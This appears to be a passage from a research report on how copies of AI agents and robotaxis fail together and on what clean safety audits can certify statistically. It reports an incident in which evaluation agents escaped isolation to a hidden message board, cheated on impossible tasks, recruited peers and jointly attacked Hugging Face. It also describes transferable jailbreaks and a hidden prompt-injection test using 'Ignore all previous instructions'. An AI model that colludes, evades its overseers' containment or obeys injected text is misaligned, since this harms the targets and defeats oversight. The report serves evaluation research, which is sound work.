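Waymo's robotaxis run copies of the same driving software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, attributes a series of illegal manoeuvres around school buses to one software release, which Waymo had deployed widely by mid-September 2025. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classed a robotaxi that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the robotaxi drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

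All 3,067 affected vehicles had the fault. Waymo knew of only 12 citations related to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, and these went to at most 0.4% of the vehicles. The vehicles didn't all break the law at once because they met school buses at different times, and even then the fault appeared only when the software decided that the vehicle was blocking the bus.

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its vehicles safely passed through "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If there were 2,000 encounters a week during the nine weeks from wide release to full repair, there was one citation per 1,500 encounters. The actual number could be much higher, and citations don't include violations that nobody recorded.

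Because the vehicles share software, one violation can be strong evidence about the rest of the fleet. NHTSA opened its investigation after a single incident in Atlanta. The Independent's *Waymo now under federal investigation after reports self-driving taxis don't stop* reports that the regulator thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given that incident and the roughly two million miles Waymo's vehicles drove every week. One human driver passing a school bus would be weak evidence about other drivers.

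The counts kept rising after the repair. By late January 2026, Austin's school district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's had documented nine, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Atlanta's count starts in May 2025, so some of its cases may predate the faulty release.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified occurred after Waymo said it had finished updating the fleet, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing.

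The new inquiry doesn't show that the repair made things worse. Only about nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the completed repair, while almost a year passed between the repair and the inquiry, so most incidents could have come after the repair even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply. To measure the repair's effect, NHTSA would need to compare incidents per school bus encounter before and after it.

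The later incidents also may not share a cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined one from 12 January in Austin. According to its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past. An evaluator who attributed every violation in the fleet to shared software would get the cause of this one wrong.

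Drivers who share no software can also fail together. Five other vehicles passed that bus, including one that was following the robotaxi. Either the scene was hard to read, like Eckhardt and Lee's difficult inputs, or some drivers copied others.

### Construction sites on two bad days

A second Waymo recall shows how failures can cluster when many copies meet a difficult situation on the same day. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Twelve of the 13 events it dates occurred on two days, five on 19 April in Phoenix and seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. The other occurred in Phoenix on 11 April.

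Thirteen independent events over those 38 days would average about one every three days. At that pace, the chance of seven on a given day would be less than one in ten million. The clustering may be somewhat weaker, because the filing mentions other events without giving their dates. It also doesn't specify whether the seven Bay Area vehicles drove into the same construction site.

Unlike the school bus fault, this problem didn't come from one identified release, and the recall covers software going back to March 2022. The vehicles could have had the weakness for years without a cluster of failures, until several met closed lanes or ramps on the same day. An evaluator who tested one vehicle at a time on varied roads might have found the fault, but wouldn't have learned that it could affect seven vehicles in a day.

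These robotaxi cases show that a fault shared by every copy can cause violations a few at a time or many at once, depending on when the copies encounter the situation that triggers it. Because the cases don't involve language-model agents, they don't provide a value of r for them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also influenced one another. METR sent investigators to OpenAI to examine transcripts and messages from the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

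The share of agents that took part depends on which agents are counted:

| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were 30,000 (an invented number) | 2.3% |
| About 1,200 agents that used the message board | 58% |
| 533 agents active on the board that had joined it at least four hours before the attack began | Over 90% |

None of these figures is the probability that an agent would join after discovering the board. The agents on it were not a random sample, because most had been given an impossible task and had gone looking for a way to cheat. The 533 had also been exposed to other agents' cheating projects for hours. METR notes that some of them may have taken part only briefly.

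METR found that the agents recognised the attack was outside the scope of their tasks but joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it". Some agents recruited others for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work traceable to one coordinating agent.

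Information also spread quickly. One agent found a way to exploit Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced it and posted the result. Hundreds of agents then switched from other projects to the attack. If every agent had been isolated, each would have had to discover the method itself.

But we can't tell from the incident how much of the joint failure came from agents influencing one another. Many of the agents also had impossible tasks, and many shared weights, though shared weights can't explain everything because more than one model was involved. Measuring the effect of influence would require running the same agents on the same tasks without a message board, and METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board.

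Nobody can calculate r from this one incident either. The intraclass correlation compares variation within groups to variation between them, so an evaluator would need many batches of agents, including batches in which nothing happened. METR's counts are also somewhat uncertain, because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts.

### Would a mix of models be safer?

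Using several models can prevent one fault from affecting every agent. Suppose an operator runs 100 copies of each of ten models, and each model has its own fault that makes all its copies break the law on one day in 1,000. The average is one violation a day, the same as with 1,000 copies of one model. But if the faults occur independently, the standard deviation falls from 32 to 10, and a day with 1,000 violations becomes practically impossible.

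In exchange, bad days become more common. About one day in 100 now has 100 violations, whereas only one day in 1,000 had any with a single model. The developer also has ten faults to find and fix instead of one.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that different models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

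In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. This held even after they corrected for accurate models agreeing more often because both are right.

These studies measured wrong answers to test questions, not violations, and they compared different models rather than copies of one. Two models can share a mistaken belief without both acting on it. An r from multiple-choice tests therefore doesn't belong in the variance formula for lawbreaking. But the results weaken the assumption that a second company's model will catch the first one's mistakes.

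Attacks can also carry over between models. In the 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues developed strings of text that got openly available models to comply with harmful requests. Some of those strings also worked on commercial models that the researchers had not used to develop them. Developers have had years to defend against that particular method, but the study showed that having different weights does not necessarily protect a model from an attack developed on another.

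There is also an argument for making agents differ on purpose. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of copies in which only those that choose the rewarded action survive to reproduce. Completing the task is rewarded 80% of the time and following a rule of conduct 20% of the time, and the rewarded action is always the same for every copy. If every copy always chooses the task, the population dies out the first time the rule is rewarded. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then makes the rewarded choice only 68% of the time instead of 80%.

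Diversity among agents could involve a similar trade-off when a law is ambiguous. Suppose a court has an 80% chance of adopting one reading of a statute and a 20% chance of adopting another, and that following the wrong reading is a violation. If all agents follow the likelier reading, they have a 20% chance of all being wrong. If they split 80 to 20 between the two readings, they can't all be wrong, but the average share in violation rises from 20% to 32%.

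This reasoning does not justify letting a few agents commit clear crimes, because in Brennan and colleagues' model, copies should never take an action that people never reward. The result also depends on strong assumptions, especially that one wrong choice eliminates a copy, whereas a firm whose agents misread a law usually pays a fine and keeps operating.

### Repairing every copy at once

Shared software also lets a developer fix every copy quickly. Waymo installed its school bus update across its fleet in 12 days. Waymo told CBS News that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Those drivers can't all be corrected with one update. An agent developer that runs its model on its own servers may be able to replace the model within hours.

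But developers first have to notice the fault. Suppose an update causes the hypothetical service's agent to break the law in one in 1,000 tasks. The service handles 200 million tasks a week, so this fault alone would cause 200,000 violations a week, compared with the usual 10,000. If detection and repair took nine weeks, as they did at Waymo, the total would be 1.8 million, more than the service normally commits in three years.

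The developer could limit the damage by giving the update to 1% of users first. The fault would then cause about 2,000 violations in the first week, compared with the normal 100 for a group that size, so a working monitor should detect it before the other 99% are exposed. This works less well for a fault that appears only in rare situations, such as tax season. Waymo's vehicles could easily have driven for weeks in summer without the school bus fault appearing, because few school buses are on the road then.

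A repair can also fail in every copy at once, or introduce a new fault into all of them. Waymo's school bus problem, for example, began with an update. When people have downloaded a model's weights and run it on their own computers, the developer may not be able to replace the faulty copies.

Identical copies seem safer if the developer can detect faults early and control every copy, and riskier otherwise. Quick repair also helps less when the harm is irreversible. If 1,000 agents delete records that the law requires their users to keep, a new version of the model won't restore those records.

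### One event or thousands?

The attack on Hugging Face had one main target, but about 700 agents took part, and they ran code on 41 worker processes on the company's servers, according to Tom's Guide. An evaluator could record one violation, 41 or about 700.

Judging agents as if they were human favours counting each one that took part. If 700 people knowingly joined a break-in, prosecutors could charge each of them, even though the company was attacked only once. The same applies when one faulty prompt causes 1,000 agents to file a fraudulent claim each, and there may be 1,000 victims.

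The number of causes is more useful than the number of violations to a developer trying to prevent the next failure. If a service has nine unrelated violations and another 1,000 from a faulty prompt, it has 1,009 violations but ten problems to fix. Both counts are needed to show how much harm occurred and that one repair could have prevented nearly all of it.

An annual violation rate can't reveal a mass failure. Suppose one service commits 10,000 unrelated violations every week, and another commits none for 51 weeks, then 520,000 in the last week because of a bad update. If both handle the same number of actions, tasks and users over the year, they have the same mean number of violations per action, task and user. If no task or user is affected twice, the shares of tasks and users affected are also the same.

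Weekly totals would reveal the bad update, but not a shared fault whose effects are spread out. Waymo's 12 citations over seven weeks averaged fewer than two a week, so no single week necessarily stood out. Grouping them by cause shows that one software release accounted for all 12. The most informative single figure is therefore the number of violations from the most common cause, reported next to the total.

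Investigators may need months to establish a cause, as the continuing inquiry into Waymo's later incidents shows. They also need a rule for how specific a cause must be. A developer can fix "a faulty prompt on 3 May", but "the model is careless" could cover almost all of the model's violations.

The number of violations from the largest cause so far also doesn't show how many the next cause could produce. A certifier would want to know the yearly chance that a single cause produces more than, say, 10,000 violations, much like HSE's limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people. A clean record provides little evidence about that chance. If identical copies all break the law together on one day in 1,000, an evaluator who watches them for a year has a 69% chance of seeing no violations, regardless of the number of copies.

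## What can an audit certify when its observations are not independent?

An audit that finds no violations puts an upper limit on an agent's violation rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. How low that limit is depends on the number of independent observations, which can be far smaller than the number of actions or tasks the auditor checked.

### The rule of three

If an agent's violation rate is p, the chance that n independent observations are all clean is (1 − p)^n. An auditor wants to rule out rates so high that a clean audit would have been unlikely, and the usual cut-off for "unlikely" is 5%:

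(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For a small p, (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3:

95% upper bound = 3/n

This is the **rule of three**, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true rate were above 3/n, an audit of this size would find at least one violation more than 95% of the time.

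Suppose an auditor tests the hypothetical service's agent on 20,000 tasks of 50 actions each and finds no violations in the million actions. The tasks come from 200 scenario families. Each family contains 100 versions of one basic situation, such as booking a trip on a tight budget. The versions differ in names, dates and amounts.

| What counts as one observation | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
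| Action | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million actions |
| Task | 20,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 tasks |
| Scenario family | 200 | 1.5% of families |

Each row is a claim about a different unit, and it holds only if the auditor sampled that unit independently. Here the auditor picked 200 families at random from a larger pool and then wrote 100 versions of each, so only the families are independent. The bottom row is the claim that at most 1.5% of families in the pool would produce at least one violation in a 100-task test.

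The bounds for actions and tasks could be much too low. If the agent either always or never breaks the law within a family, the auditor learns no more from 100 versions than from one, and the agent could be breaking the law in 1.5% of tasks, 100 times the bound in the middle row. Dependence within families can't push the bound above 1.5%, because the chance that all 100 tasks in a family are clean is never higher than the chance that any given one is.

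Even when tasks are independent, a clean audit of 20,000 tasks is weak evidence about an agent that rarely commits violations. The service's agent averages one violation per 20,000 tasks, so it would have a 37% chance of completing 20,000 independent tasks without one.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested whether a program that grades code written by AI agents would reject solutions it had previously accepted if its internet access were cut off. It rejected none of 59 solutions, which came from 25 coding tasks. They give an upper bound of 4.95% of solutions if the solutions are independent, and 11.29% of tasks if the tasks are independent. Because the samples were small, they used the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If 13 solutions that they couldn't evaluate were counted as rejections, the 4.95% bound would rise to 27.17%.

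Another 222 solutions also passed, but the offline setting made no difference to how the program graded them. If Ding and colleagues had included them, the bound would have been about 1.1%, low enough to rule out the 3% rejection rate they were looking for. They would have needed 99 relevant solutions to rule it out, and they had 59. If they had counted by task, their pool would have been too small, because the bound would have been 3.24% even if all 91 relevant tasks had passed.

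### How much correlated tasks are worth

Tasks from the same family are usually neither independent nor identical. The **design effect** measures how much their similarity increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of tasks per family and r is the intraclass correlation between tasks in the same family. The expression matches the bracketed term in the variance formula for copies. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to Kish, who introduced it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters. The paper also notes that the average cluster size is a reasonable value for m when clusters differ in size.

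The **effective sample size** is the number of tasks divided by the design effect. With 100 tasks per family and an r of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 20,000 tasks carry as much information as about 1,835 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.015% to about 0.16% of tasks.

The table shows what other audits would achieve with the same r.

| Families | Tasks per family | Total tasks | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound, tasks |
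|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,053 | 0.28% |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 1,835 | 0.16% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1,982 | 0.15% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 10,526 | 0.028% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.015% |

An auditor who ran ten times as many tasks from the original 200 families would gain almost nothing. At an r of 0.1, one family can never be worth more than 1/r = 10 independent tasks, so 200 families can never be worth more than 2,000. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for people's ratings of AI answers, where extra correlated observations become nearly redundant. To lower the bound much further, the auditor needs new families, which are presumably harder to write than old ones with the names changed.

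Measured values of r vary a lot. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes an agent stores for itself, used ten runs on each of 36 facts and found an r of 0.077. The 360 runs therefore gave about as much information as 213 independent runs.

Repeating an identical request can produce a far higher r. When Tian and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, the risk was 30% for one request but only about 43% for ten requests about the same item. These figures fit an r of roughly 0.8 if each item has its own risk. At that value, ten requests about one item provide about as much information as 1.2 independent requests.

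### Adjusting a clean audit

The 0.16% is an approximation because it treats 1,835 as a number of real trials, while the design effect describes the variance of an average. Kaur calls this use of the design effect a heuristic and recommends modelling the correlation directly, for example with a **beta-binomial model**. This model assumes that each family has its own violation rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and calculates the chance that every task in every family is clean. For the audit of 200 families, with r still at 0.1, it gives an upper bound of about 0.065%.

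That is less than half of 0.16%, but it depends on the beta distribution being right. If all the risk lies in a few families where the agent breaks the law in about a tenth of tasks, r is also 0.1 and the bound is 0.15%. No other distribution with the same r gives a higher bound, so the design effect is slightly too cautious in this example.

A bigger problem is that an auditor can't estimate r from a clean audit, because the results don't vary between or within families. The estimate has to come from a test in which violations did occur, such as one with built-in traps. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate r from repeated runs, as the share of total variance that lies between tasks. But r for violations may differ between a trap test and ordinary work.

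If r were 0.8 instead of 0.1, the bound adjusted for the design effect would be 1.2%. An auditor who can't justify a value of r should report a bound of 1.5% of tasks, which holds for every r as long as the families are independent.

### What evaluators do in practice

Much of current practice starts from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller advised evaluators to calculate clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between scores in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions carried only about a ninth of the information that their number suggested. Miller also recommended reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

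He also showed why asking the same question repeatedly has limited value. In his example, getting two answers to each question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Miller's formula doesn't work for a clean audit, because when every score is the same, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise this false certainty and show in simulations that intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are often too narrow in other cases. With 100 independent questions, their 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Intervals based on clustered standard errors were also too narrow in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian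 methods, which they extend to clustered questions by giving each cluster its own success rate.

Several studies from 2026 resample whole clusters instead. A program draws clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test had, then recalculates the violation rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents break workplace rules when told to persist, has two versions of each of 97 scenarios. It resamples the 97 scenarios rather than the 194 tasks, so the two versions stay together. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides free software for this and warns that the standard exact intervals assume independent scores.

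Resampling and the design effect can lead to different conclusions. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, the design-effect interval for a difference between two groups of runs included zero, but the interval from resampling the 36 facts did not. The paper favors the resampling result because resampling works with the statistic actually calculated, whereas the design effect is a rule of thumb.

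But resampling doesn't help with a clean audit either, because every resample of 200 clean families is clean. Tian and colleagues had a similar problem when they resampled clusters to estimate how much more often agents broke a rule after a correct decision about a similar item than in control episodes. For three of their 13 models, the control episodes contained no violations. They warn that the resampled bound is too optimistic in such cases, and they add a test that randomly reverses the sign of each cluster's difference and checks how often the result is as extreme as the observed one.

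The p-value of that test depends on how many clusters contain a violation. If there are k of them, it is 2/2^k.

| Model | Control violations | Violations after a similar decision | p-value | Clusters with a violation, implied by the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0 of 1,536 | 58 of 1,536 | 0.058 | About 5 of 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 1,536 | 17 of 1,536 | 0.0009 | About 11 of 48 |

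Qwen's 17 violations are spread over more situations than Gemma's 58, so they are stronger evidence of a general effect. Tian and colleagues therefore rely on repetitions of the experiment for Gemma.

Developers' reports rarely contain enough information for such calculations. Kaur reviewed nine documents that AI companies had published about their models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how the trials were correlated.

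### Searching for rare paths

An agent may take a dangerous path in only a tiny fraction of runs of the same task. By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a path that occurs once in 10,000 runs. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few sampled runs will miss such paths and that evaluators should search for them.

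Their program, BOA, explores the different ways an agent could continue from the same prompt. It extends the agent's output four tokens at a time, branching into several possible continuations, and a second language model rates how safe each one looks. BOA first explores many branches, then concentrates on those most likely to become unsafe, and drops any that are too improbable. When a branch ends in a tool call, BOA carries out the call in a test environment and continues the search from the result. It then calculates a safety score, the share of the explored probability that belongs to safe paths.

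Lin and colleagues tested four older open-weight models on 72 prompts from a public benchmark of risky tasks, though they give 48 when describing how they chose the prompts. The benchmark normally runs each prompt once, with the model always picking its most likely next token. On prompts that all four models passed this way, the best model averaged a safety score of 0.88, so BOA had found unsafe paths that the single run missed. For most models, the search used about as many tokens per prompt as 10 to 20 ordinary runs.

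BOA also exposed a weakness to less obvious attacks. In seven cases, the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the data an agent read, with or without the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions". All four models had lower safety scores without the phrase, perhaps because it warns a model that something is wrong.

Lin and colleagues compared BOA with one run per prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that BOA beats repeated sampling. If a prompt had a 12% chance of leading to an unsafe path, ten ordinary runs would include at least one unsafe path 72% of the time. In describing the experiment, Lin and colleagues define the score as the fraction of explored paths that are safe. Because BOA deliberately explores unsafe paths, a score of 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean a 12% violation rate. For now, search seems better suited to finding violations than to certifying a rate. It also needs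 the model's probabilities for each token, which an outside auditor may not be able to get.

### What more runs cannot reveal

BOA searches from the prompts it is given, so it can't find a fault that appears only in an untested situation, and neither can more runs of the same prompts. Gemma-4-E4B had no violations in 1,536 control episodes, which would give an upper bound of 0.2% if the episodes were independent. But it broke the rule in 3.8% of episodes when it had already dealt correctly with a similar item. More control episodes would have lowered the bound without revealing these violations.

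Running more copies of the same model has the same limitation, because a thousand copies working through the same 200 families mostly repeat the same 200 observations. If a fault affects one family in 1,000, an auditor who tests 200 families chosen at random has an 82% chance of missing it, however many copies are used.

Kaur shows that a clean test on one mix of situations puts no limit on the violation rate in a different mix, unless the auditor has reason to think the two are alike. When Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 messages from real users, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Real attackers' messages could be closer to the test prompts, but for ordinary work an auditor would do better to draw scenario families at random from real requests to agents.

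Isolated runs also can't show how copies influence each other. Sadon and colleagues blocked every change to their simulated company's records, so no agent could leave anything behind for the next one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, and 10,000 clean runs without a message board wouldn't show how agents behave when they share one.

To find out how agents behave in a group, an auditor has to test them together, and each group counts as one observation. If none of 20 separate groups of 1,000 agents commits a violation, the auditor has tested 20,000 agents but can only conclude that at most 14% of such groups would commit one.

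### Sampling unit and reporting unit

The **sampling unit** is what the auditor draws independently, and the **reporting unit** is what the published rate is divided by. The two can differ. For example, an auditor can report violations per task but calculate the uncertainty from differences between task families.

The reporting unit should match the claim the audit has to support. If a certified threshold limits the share of tasks with a violation, the auditor should report that share, and should commit to doing so before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer could pick whichever unit gives the most impressive number, such as "under 3 violations per million actions".

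The sampling unit depends on how the auditor collected the data. The auditor should identify anything that could make several observations fail together, such as a shared template, user or database, and treat the observations that share it as one cluster. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) changes how three benchmarks present the same threats and clusters runs at the level where each change was made, which is the tool in one benchmark and the test case in the other two. Kaur similarly counts a human expert who tries 100 attacks, each adapted to the result of the one before, as a single trial.

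In records of real use, the user is often a better sampling unit than the task, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. An auditor samples some things only once. If every test used the same model version, for example, the audit's bound applies only to that version.

Confusing the units can make a result impossible to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and didn't report how many were harmful. If each of the four prompts had between one and five harmful responses and the other prompts had none, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

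For the clean audit of 200 families, the auditor could report an upper bound of 0.16% of tasks if r is 0.1, or 1.5% with no assumption about r. If the threshold were 1% of tasks, the agent would pass only if r were below about 0.66, so the certifier would need evidence that tasks in the same family are similar enough to one another to keep r below that value.
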